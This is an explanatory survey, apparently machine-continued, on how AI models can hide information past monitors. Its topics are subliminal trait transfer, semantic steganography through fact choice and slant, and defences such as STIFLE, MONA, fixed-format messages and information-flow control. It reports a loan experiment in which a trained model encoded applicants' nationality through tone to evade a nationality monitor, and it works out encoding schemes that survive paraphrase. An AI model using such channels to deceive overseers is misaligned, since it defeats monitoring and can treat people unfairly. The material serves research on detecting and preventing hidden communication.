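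None of these experiments involved a subliminal trait, so the results may not carry over to one. In the experiments, the harm is visible in the text, and the rewriter can move the text away from it. A solution written by an owl-loving teacher is already harmless, so the reference examples give the rewriter no particular reason to change it. The examples might still help by making the wording more like that of other authors, but nobody seems to have tested this.

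### Looking for an unknown trait

Nearly all tests of subliminal learning check the student only for the trait that the researchers gave the teacher. Zhao and Zhong (2026) found in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* that this can miss a leak. They gave each teacher one of 30 traits in a category, such as a favourite colour, and measured how much training raised the probability of each of the 30 in the student. In 75% of cases, another trait gained more than the teacher's own. For example, when the teacher loved emerald, the student's probability of "green" rose more than that of "emerald".

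The teacher's trait came first among 30 candidates in 25% of cases, compared with about 3% expected by chance. In over half of all cases, a closely related trait ranked above it. A developer who paraphrases a dataset and then finds no preference for emerald should therefore also check for green. If the trait is unknown, there is no obvious list of questions to ask.

Egan and colleagues' method, STIFLE, searches the student's weights for a trait that the developer has not identified. It requires several datasets on different tasks, all written by the same teacher. The developer trains a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records how the weights change. A trait that affects everything the teacher writes should change the weights in much the same way each time, while the skills the student learns will vary with the task.

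A small example shows how this separates the two. Suppose three datasets move the student by 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 units along the direction of the trait, and by 2, 6 and 10 units along the direction of some useful skill. The average change is 1 for the trait and 6 for the skill, so an average alone would point mostly at the skill. STIFLE in effect divides each average by its variance, which is about 0.007 for the trait and 10.7 for the skill. The results are 150 and 0.56, and the trait now dominates. With many overlapping directions, the same calculation becomes

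estimated direction ∝ S⁻¹ × (average weight change)

where S is a matrix that records how the weight changes vary between datasets. Egan and colleagues prove that the estimate will be close to the trait's direction if the trait is much more consistent than any skill and varies independently of the skills.

They tested it on a Qwen model with ten tasks, including number sequences, lists of names, code and news summaries. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine and removed it from the trained student. When they removed the right amount, the preference for the animal disappeared in every case they tested, and performance on the task held up.

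To find out what the trait is, a developer can push the model much further along the estimated direction. When the students were pushed far enough, they began to mention the teacher's animal in answers to unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. When they were pushed further still, their answers became gibberish. The method always returns some direction, even if the teacher had no trait, so a person has to read the answers and decide whether they reveal one.

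Egan and colleagues describe earlier defences as needing to know the trait in advance, which is true of mentioning owls in the system prompt but not of liminal training or rewriting. Unlike those last two methods, STIFLE can show the developer what the student has picked up. It also doesn't change the text, so it can't introduce wrong figures or a rewriter's own traits. However, it needs access to the model's weights and more than one dataset.

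STIFLE compares datasets that one teacher produced for different tasks and treats whatever they share as suspect. The consensus method instead uses datasets from different sources for the same task, where shared content is presumably useful. A developer who bought only one dataset could use neither method, which leaves rewriting the data or changing how the student trains.

The evidence for STIFLE so far comes from one 7-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA, and covers only animal preferences. The teacher also had the same system prompt for every task, which made the trait about as consistent as it could be. Egan and colleagues have not tested traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors. Such a trait might leave a trace in only some datasets, and would then be hard to distinguish from a skill using this method.

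## Messages carried by what a text says

Semantic steganography hides messages in the content that readers want: which facts a text includes, how much space each one gets, their order and how favourably the writer judges them. Watermarks and subliminal traits are instead carried by token choices that readers have no reason to care about. *Semantic Steganography* (2024) used the term for hiding data in the meaning of generated text, and found that most of its messages survived rewriting that preserved the meaning well.

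### Choosing two facts out of four

Suppose a model writes a short report on a used car. Four facts about the car are equally relevant: it has new tyres, a recent service, one previous owner and low mileage. The report has room for two of them. There are six ways to pick two facts out of four, and every resulting report is true. If the sender and receiver have agreed on what each pair means, the choice carries up to

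log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits

A faithful paraphraser may change "one previous owner" to "a single owner before now", but the receiver can still see which two facts the report mentions, so all 2.6 bits get through. In a report of 100 characters, that is about 26 bits per kilobyte, compared with Roger and Greenblatt's figure of 3 bits per kilobyte for the schemes they paraphrased.

A text can carry more bits when there are more facts to choose from. Choosing 10 facts out of 20 allows 184,756 different reports, or about 17.5 bits. In the car report, choosing which fact comes first adds one bit, and presenting each fact as either impressive or merely adequate adds two, for a total of about 5.6 bits. A paraphraser might change the order of the facts, but it should keep the judgements, because they are part of the meaning.

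These are upper limits. The sender can reach 2.6 bits only by using all six pairs equally often, and real facts are rarely equally relevant. If the car had also failed its safety inspection, a report that left this out would look suspicious to anyone who knew. A careful sender would have to include it, leaving four options for the other fact, or two bits.

### The loan-application experiment

A model can learn to signal through content without anyone designing a code. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to assess invented loan applications in two steps. The model first summarised an application, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. A separate model rated each summary from 0 to 10 for any reference to nationality, and the trained model lost up to one point of reward based on that rating. It gained one point if its decision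 matched the correct answer and lost one if it did not.

The researchers deliberately made nationality useful. They marked an application for acceptance if the applicant's income exceeded their expenses, then reversed a random 30% of these answers. Finally, they made every applicant marked for acceptance Welsh and every other applicant English. A model that used nationality could always be right, while one that ignored it could be right at most 70% of the time, for an average reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

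With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored well above 0.4, while its average penalty for mentioning nationality stayed below 0.002. To check that nationality was causing the decisions, the researchers switched it in each application and left everything else the same, including the answer they counted as correct. The model's score fell sharply.

One pair of summaries shows how the model did this. The applicant is a teacher with a master's degree, an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, asking to borrow $5,000. The model wrote that she had "a very low debt-to-income ratio" and a stable profession when she was Welsh, but that she had very little disposable income and should have her employment history checked when she was English. Both versions give the same figures. The favourable version is misleading, because she has only $355 a year left over. The warning in the English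 version is reasonable, so someone who read only that version would probably find nothing wrong with it.

The model also mentioned missing information selectively. Late in training, it sometimes made a fairly strong application look weak by noting that the application did not include a credit history or the purpose of the loan. None of the applications included either, so the model could mention or omit this in any summary.

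The penalty for mentioning nationality made little difference. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed it, so the model was rewarded for discussing nationality. The model still conveyed nationality through tone without stating it. The researchers think the original model already tended not to mention nationality, which limited what it tried during training. A model can therefore learn to convey information through tone even when nobody penalises it for stating that information directly.

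### Who can read the slant

A signal in a summary's tone may not need prior agreement, because other models also respond to tone. In another version of the experiment, Farquhar and colleagues rewarded the summarising model based on the decisions of a fixed model that had not trained on the task. The summarising model quickly learned to sway those decisions by making its summaries more positive or negative according to nationality.

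They also gave summaries from different stages of ordinary training to an untrained model and compared its reward with the trained model's. Early in training, the trained model had little advantage, which suggests that it was using a slant any model could follow. Its advantage then grew to about half of its reward. The researchers suggest that it had found a better way to pass nationality from the summary to the decision, one that somewhat reduced the untrained model's performance.

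The evidence for this later, more private stage is weaker than the evidence for the slant, because a growing advantage over the untrained model could partly reflect better judgement of the applicants' finances. A model with no incentive to slant its summaries gained a similar advantage by learning to judge those finances.

Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They trained it to write positive summaries for Welsh applicants and negative ones for English applicants, and penalised explicit mentions of nationality. They then asked the trained model and the original Qwen model to predict the loan decision from the summaries, and both were right 88% of the time.

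Reading the summary raised the trained model's accuracy by 11 percentage points and the original model's by about 22, because the original model did worse without it. The normalised steganographic gap, which is positive when the trained model can use something in the summary that the original model can't, was −1. Anwar and colleagues conclude that the summaries contained no secret code for the decision. They see no conflict with the earlier results, because differences in the model and in the stability of training meant they observed only the public stage.

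The same models failed when asked for the applicant's nationality. The trained model was right 44% of the time and the original model 46%, so the measure again detected no secret code. But in this dataset, nationality and the correct decision each determine the other. Anyone who knew that favourable summaries meant Welsh applicants could have named the nationality about 88% of the time. Both models could tell whether a summary was favourable, but neither used this to infer nationality. A monitor that looks only for signs of nationality can miss the signal for the same reason.

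An accuracy of 88% corresponds to about 0.47 bits per summary under the one-bit capacity formula, and some of that information comes from the applicants' finances. The channel is tiny, but one bit is enough to treat an applicant unfairly.

### Whether to call it steganography

Farquhar and colleagues describe the slant as steganography because the model appears to follow the required process while secretly passing on something it is supposed to leave out. They believe they were the first to show steganography arising in a standard reinforcement learning set-up for language models.

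Karpov, who has written several forum posts on hidden reasoning, disagrees that the loan summaries are steganography and calls them "dog-whistling". In his view, steganography has to look innocent and require a special way of reading, such as a secret key or a decoding method that the monitor does not have. Reading the loan summaries requires neither, because a monitor can give a summary to the same model and see what it decides. In a literature survey in *artkpv's shortform*, Karpov counts the signal as a single bit and questions whether that is enough to be a hidden message. A person could convey as much by looking happy or sad, without any explicit code.

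Other classifications are compatible with both views. *Hidden Reasoning in LLMs* proposes a taxonomy that includes semantic steganography but has a separate category for text that manipulates a monitor into believing a model's behaviour is harmless. Anwar and colleagues list the original loan summaries as an example of semantic steganography, but conclude that the slant in their own replication is not steganographic, because any capable model can use it.

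Much of the disagreement about whether the slant is hidden comes from asking about different information. Any careful reader can see how favourable a summary is. But the reader can't tell from a single summary whether nationality influenced it, because an honest writer might be just as cautious about the same applicant.

Anwar and colleagues argue that whether information is hidden always depends on who is reading. They suggest using human overseers, or models that approximate human understanding, as a fixed standard. A signal would then count as steganographic if it carries decision-relevant information that people can't access.

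Karpov thinks dog-whistling is the most probable future threat of this kind, because models may learn to coordinate bad behaviour through innocent-looking phrases that got past filters during training. How serious this would be depends on how much information such phrases can carry, which he regards as the main open question.

### Catching a slant and catching a code

A monitor can catch a public slant by reading the text, but only if it checks for the kind of slant the text contains. Farquhar and colleagues' monitor rated summaries only for references to nationality. A monitor that also had the application could check whether each judgement followed from the figures. It should then flag the claim that the Welsh teacher has a very low debt-to-income ratio, since her expenses take up more than 99% of her income.

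This would not catch every slant. Cautious remarks about the English teacher are justified, as is noting that the credit history is missing. The unfairness shows only when similar applicants are treated differently. A tester can reveal it by switching the nationality and comparing the two summaries, as the researchers did, but must know or guess which detail to switch.

A reader can't detect a private mapping from a single message. An honest writer could also produce a report that mentions the car's new tyres and recent service, since both facts are true and relevant. The report would read the same whether or not that pair of facts had a hidden meaning. Dineen and colleagues' monitor approved security updates that carried a secret for the same reason.

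An auditor who can rerun the sender has a better chance, because the auditor can choose the secret and see how the messages change. Dineen and colleagues define a measure, V, of how often an ideal reader who knew the sender's habits would guess the secret correctly. For K equally likely secrets,

V = (1/K) × Σₘ maxₛ P(m | s)

Here P(m | s) is the probability that the sender writes message m when the secret is s. The formula takes the highest such probability for each message, adds these up and divides by K.

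Suppose the secret is "yes" or "no" and the sender uses only two versions of the car report. One mentions the tyres and the service, and the other mentions the previous owner and the mileage. The sender uses the first version 70% of the time when the secret is "yes" and 20% of the time when it is "no". V is then ½ × (0.7 + 0.8) = 0.75, so the ideal reader would be right 75% of the time, compared with 50% without the report.

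The auditor needs to know which secret to vary, but does not need to know the code. The test takes many runs, because chance differences between a few reports can look like a signal. For longer texts, the auditor would first have to group reports by the facts they contain, because few would be identical. If the code depends on earlier exchanges, the sender must have its record of those exchanges during the test.

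### Removing the incentive

A developer can also train a model so that it gains nothing from slanting a summary. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a summary earns credit for the decision that follows it, so training reinforces any tone that leads to the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues' alternative, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), gives each step credit only for its own rating:

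| Training method | What the summary earns credit for |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | The monitor's rating of the summary, plus the reward for the later decision |
| MONA | The monitor's rating of the summary |

Under MONA, the decision still receives its own reward, so the model can learn to make good use of whatever the summary contains. With the same data and monitor, the model wrote more neutral summaries and scored about 0.4, the best possible without knowing the applicant's nationality. Switching the nationality did not change its score.

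MONA does not require anyone to detect the slant or rewrite the text, but the overseer's rating of a step must not depend on what happens afterwards. The experiment with the fixed decision-maker used MONA but broke this rule by rating each summary on the decision that followed, and the slant came back.

The method also prevents a model from learning useful strategies whose value the overseer can't foresee, and Farquhar and colleagues do not recommend it for the systems of early 2025. It would not prevent codes that form without further training, as those of Dineen and colleagues' agents did.

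### What a rewriter has to give up

A rewriter can remove such a signal only by changing or withholding the content that carries it. The aggressive paraphraser's factual errors in the six-code test did not remove it, probably because a few wrong figures do not change the overall judgement. On a science benchmark, *Conceptual Steganography* found that 89% to 99% of messages hidden in the content of three models' reasoning were still fully recoverable after ordinary paraphrasing. This fell to between 20% and 41% when the rewriter was told what to flatten.

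The car report shows that a rewriter can remove half of the content and still let a yes-or-no message through. Suppose the rewriter sees only the finished report and deletes one of its two facts at random. The receiver then sees one of four possible facts and can't tell which other fact was there, so the capacity falls from 2.6 bits to one. The sender can deliver that one bit reliably by using only two pairs that have no fact in common. If the tyres and the service mean "yes", and the previous owner and the mileage mean "no", whichever fact remains gives the answer.

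A rewriter that has all four facts can remove the signal in the selection by listing them all, always reporting the same two, or choosing two at random without looking at the sender's choice. But listing everything makes the report longer, a fixed pair may not suit every car, and a random pair may leave out what a particular buyer needs to know. The rewriter must also avoid adding its own slant, which is harder if it can see information that the report is supposed to leave out.

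Someone therefore has to decide which content the task needs. This is easy in the loan experiment, because the researchers know how they created the data. Apart from nationality, only income and expenses help predict the correct decision. A rewriter could pass on those two figures and delete every comment, and a decision-maker could still reach the 70% accuracy possible without nationality.

A real lender might want some of the comments. For example, sales jobs often have variable income, and a summary that says so could help the lender judge whether an applicant can keep up the payments. Deleting such remarks may make decisions worse, but keeping them allows the sender to encode a message by including them for some applicants and not others. Karpov makes a similar point about difficult mathematics and biology, where heavy paraphrasing could destroy subtle reasoning along with any hidden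 message.

The rewriter can't resolve this from one summary, because the same remark may be a useful warning about one applicant and a signal about another. The lender could instead decide in advance which facts and judgements every summary must contain, for instance by requiring a form with fixed fields. A remark about variable income would then appear for every salesperson or for none, and its presence would reveal only the applicant's job.

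## Fresh drafts and fixed formats in place of paraphrase

A form with fixed fields lets the sender choose only what to enter in each field. Re-sampling can remove even that choice, because another model writes the text again from the original task.

### Starting again from the question

If a trusted model sees only the user's question and writes its own answer, the sender's text can't affect that answer. Nothing hidden in the text gets through, including signals in its meaning that a faithful paraphrase would keep. The new answer could still reveal a secret that the trusted model found in the task itself, but the sender would have no part in that.

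A fresh draft from a trusted model also discards the sender's useful work. If the trusted model can answer well alone, nobody needs the stronger model, and if it can't, the fresh draft will be worse. Re-sampling therefore helps mainly when the new draft uses something from the old text, and whatever it uses can carry hidden bits. A yes-or-no verdict can carry at most one bit, while a free-text hint can carry as many as any other sentence of the same length.

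The comparison that Roger and Greenblatt made on maths questions, introduced earlier, also covered deleting GPT-4's reasoning or replacing it with a stock passage. The methods differed in what they let through:

| Method | What passes from GPT-4's text |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 paraphrases with the question in view | The relevant reasoning and the final answer |
| GPT-3.5 writes new reasoning | The final answer, attached afterwards |
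| GPT-3.5 writes new reasoning with a hint | The final answer, shown beforehand |
| No reasoning, or the same stock passage every time | The final answer |

Paraphrasing with access to the question also beat these cruder methods. The scores measure how good the reasoning looked to a judge, not whether the final answer was right. Every method in the table keeps GPT-4's answer, so a user who wanted only the correct option would have lost little or nothing by deleting the reasoning. The comparison matters more to someone who wants to learn from the reasoning or check it. Newly written reasoning may also have scored badly because it led to a different answer from the one attached to it.

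Roger and Greenblatt did not run this comparison on open-ended questions, where the two models' scores were too close. Nobody seems to have published a repeat with newer models. The consensus method for training data, described earlier, is a more recent use of regeneration, but it needs several independent datasets.

A fresh draft is also unsafe if someone who knows the secret chooses it. Picking one of four drafts can convey two bits, even if a trusted model wrote all four.

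### Counting the messages a form allows

A form limits the sender's choices. A typed field accepts only one kind of entry, such as a date. A closed vocabulary restricts a field to listed options, rounding reduces the number of possible amounts, and a fixed order stops the sender from signalling by rearranging the fields.

This makes it possible to count the remaining choices. In *Don't Judge an Agent by Its Messages* (2026), Pandey, Duttagupta and colleagues give the limit for a form that allows K different messages:

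hidden information per message ≤ log₂ K bits

The limit holds for any code, including one not yet invented, so nobody has to test the form against particular hiding schemes.

Suppose the lender's form has five fields with four options each. It can be filled in 4⁵ = 1,024 ways, so it can carry at most 10 bits. If a program fills in the bands for income, expenses and loan size from records that the receiver may see anyway, the sender controls only its ratings of job security and overall risk. That leaves 4² = 16 possibilities, or 4 bits.

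Even small freedoms in the format leave room for more hidden bits. If the sender could put the five fields in any order, the choice among 120 orders could carry up to 6.9 more bits. If it could leave any field blank, each field would have five options and the limit would rise from 10 bits to 11.6. A field for a whole-dollar amount between 1 and 1,000 can carry about 10 bits by itself, but only 3.3 if the form uses bands of $100.

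The limit also applies to each message separately, so 25 messages with 4 free bits each could carry 100 bits. The sender may need only a few. In the simplest game that Dineen and colleagues ran, agents chose from four ready-made summaries. This closed format had a limit of two bits, exactly enough for the four secret values that the agents learned to signal, whereas a single standard reply would have left them no choice to signal with. The researchers shuffled the summaries before every round, so a summary's position in the list could not have carried the signal.

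### Forms with one right answer

A form is much safer when the task determines how to fill it in. Pandey and colleagues had a small Qwen model read invented incident reports and send each to the right one of 16 destinations. Its messages gave the type of fault, the severity and a short summary. The reports also contained administrative details that the task did not require, and the sender conveyed one bit of this information by choosing among ordinary-looking messages.

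Without a fixed format, a decoder recovered the private bit from all 8,192 test messages. When a program replaced each message with one of 17 standard strings, one for each destination and one for messages it could not read, recovery fell to 49.95%, about the same as guessing. The program still sent 98.6% of the incidents to the right place. It could not affect this routing accuracy, because the receiver had only ever used the fault type and severity.

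Seventeen strings could in principle carry 4.1 bits. But the report determines the correct destination, so a message can reveal something about the private bit only if it names the wrong one. When the private bit is equally likely to be zero or one for every destination, Pandey and colleagues prove that

information about the private bit ≤ 2ε

where ε is the share of messages that do not name the correct destination. In their test this was 1.4%, which gives a limit of 0.028 bits per message. A sender that wanted to pass on one unchanging bit in full would need at least 36 messages. The limit holds even if the sender and receiver share a secret key. To leak more, the sender would have to make more mistakes, and someone checking the results could notice. With 10% of messages wrong, the limit would still be only 0.2 bits.

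The program discarded the sender's summary, so this approach doesn't work for a receiver that needs free text.

### Choosing between harmless messages

Many tasks allow several acceptable messages. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026) show in *Selection-Invariant Communication Compilers for Privacy-Aware Multi-Agent LLM Workflows* that the choice between them can reveal a secret even when each message would be harmless alone. For instance, a personnel agent might know that an employee depends on a visa. If it sends a bare receipt in sensitive cases and a short explanation in others, the receipt signals that the case is sensitive.

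Xu and colleagues tested a selector that had access to the private fact and ranked the possible messages by how much each would reveal. Its messages still raised an attacker's accuracy at guessing the fact by 22.5 percentage points. Most of this gain came from the form of the message, since an attacker with only masked messages of equal length gained almost as much.

Their remedy is a program that chooses the form from the type of request and fills it with authorised values. It may vary the wording, but only at random and without looking at private data. If the result would not meet the request, the program always sends the same refusal. The decision to refuse must also depend only on authorised information, because otherwise the refusals would carry a hidden message.

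They compared this program with other methods on 100 tasks. The last column gives the increase in the attacker's accuracy from reading the messages.

| Message | Met the receiver's requirements | Attacker's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Secret removed, related facts kept | 100% | 47 points |
| Model told to share only what is necessary | 100% | 30 points |
| Message reworded to protect privacy | 100% | 31 points |
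| Fixed abstract message | 61% | 4 points |
| Receipt only | 32% | 1 point |
| Form matched to the request | 100% | 0 points |

In a separate test, replacing each fact with a hand-written paraphrase only reduced the attacker's gain from 53 points to 31. The matched form reduced it to 3 points, which may be due to chance.

The matched form scored perfectly partly because the researchers designed it for the kinds of request in the test. When a receiver asked for the raw evidence, the program rejected the request and referred it elsewhere. The method also can't help if an authorised value reveals the secret.

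### A restricted language for agents

Two agents arranging a trip need to say more than a routing code can express. *Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) describes restricted languages for travel, property and insurance. A model turns each message from an outside agent into fields such as the price per night, and a program deletes any entry that breaks the rules. A fixed list can't cover every hotel, so the program replaces names with labels such as "hotel_3" and restores them when the user's assistant replies.

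A second filter makes the user's personal data less precise before the assistant sees it, so a home address might become "the Paris area". The table shows results for GPT-5 on travel planning, where the outside agent tried either to extract private data or to manipulate the assistant. The last column gives the share of the task that the assistant completed during the attempts to extract data.

| Protection | Private data extracted | Assistant manipulated | Task completed |
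|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.5% | 55.3% | 96.6% |
| Less precise data only | 29.3% | 30.8% | 98.8% |
| Restricted language only | 20.7% | 1.1% | 95.6% |
| Both | 7.8% | 3.3% | 95.6% |

The restricted language helps to protect private data because it has no field for unnecessary questions, such as one about prescriptions. Making data less precise also seems to work better than a filter that either passes each personal detail in full or blocks it. On half of the user profiles, 67% of attempts to extract data succeeded against such a filter, compared with 5.5% against the restricted language and less precise data together. This comparison does not isolate the effect of reducing precision, because the filter was used without the restricted language.

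These figures measure persuasion and careless disclosure, so they are weak evidence about agents that want to exchange secrets. The languages have between 112 and 217 fields, and even with only two options per field, a message that fills 112 fields could carry 112 bits.

Some attacks still worked within the format. About three-quarters of the remaining successful manipulations involved real products or extras, such as additional insurance, that did not match what the user wanted. Some private details also got through because the user's records contained free text in a permitted field, such as recent insurance claims.

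### Rules that follow the data

A fixed format limits what a message can contain, while information-flow rules can block a message because of what its sender has read. The simplest precaution is to keep the secret from the sender. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes this precaution from systems that track restrictions on data after a model has read it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) presents Fides, a system of the second kind. Fides labels each piece of data with who may read it and whether its source is trusted. A model's output inherits the strictest labels of everything the model read. Before an agent sends a message, a program checks whether the recipient may see data with those labels.

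The check ignores wording, so writing in code doesn't help the sender, but it restricts innocent messages just as much. Under a strict version of these rules, the sender in Dineen and colleagues' security task could not have sent the customer's agent any text of its own.

Fides can make exceptions for outputs that carry little information. Its labels can record whether an output is a yes-or-no value, a choice from a list or free text. For example, an agent that needs to know whether any email requests a meeting can ask an isolated model that may answer only yes or no. The agent then receives at most one bit of information from the emails, which a policy could allow.

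Costa and colleagues tested Fides with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. An ordinary agent with no rules followed 152 malicious instructions planted in its data, while Fides with its rules followed none. In tests without attacks, the ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the four settings. Adding the rules to this agent reduced the average to 42%, while Fides averaged 50%. The tested version did not force outputs into fixed types, so the results don't measure how well the one-bit exception works.

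Newer models seem to lose less. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) extends CaMeL, an earlier system that divides an agent into two models. One plans the work from trusted instructions, while the other reads untrusted data but can't use tools. When each agent was protected separately, one could still copy untrusted text into its instructions to the next. The extended version sends instructions and data through separate channels.

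Across five models, 12.9% of attacks succeeded with no protection, 0.2% with separately protected agents, and none with the extended version. On another set of tasks, protecting the agents separately lowered task success by an average of 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Separating the channels lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the two strongest.

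In these attacks, outsiders planted instructions, so the results do not measure secret communication between agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues also switched off the rules about who may receive which data. Their data channel delivers text unchanged, so a hidden message in it would arrive intact. Untrusted data can also determine which branch of a prepared plan an agent follows, and a choice among four branches could carry two more bits.

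### Signals outside the form

A receiver may also learn something from when a message arrives, or whether it arrives at all. Costa and colleagues state that their guarantee does not cover timing, the length of network packets or the order in which an agent uses its tools.

The choice of when to send a form can carry more information than the form itself. A sender who can choose any minute within an hour can convey 5.9 bits, compared with 4 bits for the two free fields in the lender's form. The option to send nothing adds much less, because it acts as a seventeenth message and raises the form's limit from 4 bits to about 4.1.

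A defender can have separate software send messages of equal length at fixed times, with a standard entry when there is nothing to report. This removes the sender's control over timing and silence, but urgent messages have to wait.

### Text that resists both methods

Both methods work poorly when the most valuable part of a text is also the hardest to replace. A weak trusted model can't write a proof it couldn't have found itself, and a fixed form has no field for an unexpected idea. A paraphraser can at least work from the original argument. But Roger and Greenblatt warn that even paraphrasing may lower quality too much if the best models become far more capable than the best model that can't hide messages.

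A weak rewriter may be unable to produce a good alternative or tell which changes are safe, as with the unusual examples and function calls discussed earlier. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising unusual examples, requiring the original model to take any large prime number from a common cryptographic library, and setting coding standards that leave fewer optional choices.

Restrictions like these still let the sender choose the overall design of a program. Abdelnabi and colleagues expect their language to work less well for code and open-ended collaboration than for travel bookings, because more of its fields would have to contain free text. Replacing that text with labels could remove information the receiver needs.

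Exact numbers are easier to protect if they come from a known source. A program can recalculate an invoice total and correct the sender's figure. It can't recalculate a measurement that only the sender has seen, and rounding the measurement may remove necessary detail. If the sender can freely choose the last two digits of a figure, those digits can carry up to 6.6 bits of a hidden message.

Fides suggests another solution for numbers that are already stored. The model refers to a value by a variable name, and a program inserts the actual value when the agent uses a tool. The model then can't alter the digits, although it may still choose which value to send.

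### Cost and delay

Fixed formats can require very little compute. Xu and colleagues' program makes no model calls. Abdelnabi and colleagues' checker takes less than a millisecond, but a model first has to convert each message, and their personal-data filter needs another model call. Neither call includes the earlier conversation, so neither needs more compute as the conversation gets longer.

Information-flow systems can use much more computation. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL used 2.82 times as many input tokens and 2.73 times as many output tokens as an unprotected GPT-4o agent on the median AgentDojo task. A simpler filter used 2.67 times as many output tokens but about half as many input tokens.

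Re-sampling requires the trusted model to write a complete new answer. It can start at once and add little delay if it uses nothing from the sender, but if it needs the sender's answer as a hint, it has to wait for that answer, as a paraphraser does. Roger and Greenblatt's 2023 estimate of the cost of paraphrasing, given earlier, is too old to use for current models.

Designing the form can also take a lot of work. Abdelnabi and colleagues had a model derive the fields and privacy rules from recorded conversations. In a small test, 16 of 24 attacks succeeded without protection, and one succeeded with rules based on a quarter of the recordings. The recordings show only what people and their assistants shared, which may be more than they wanted to.
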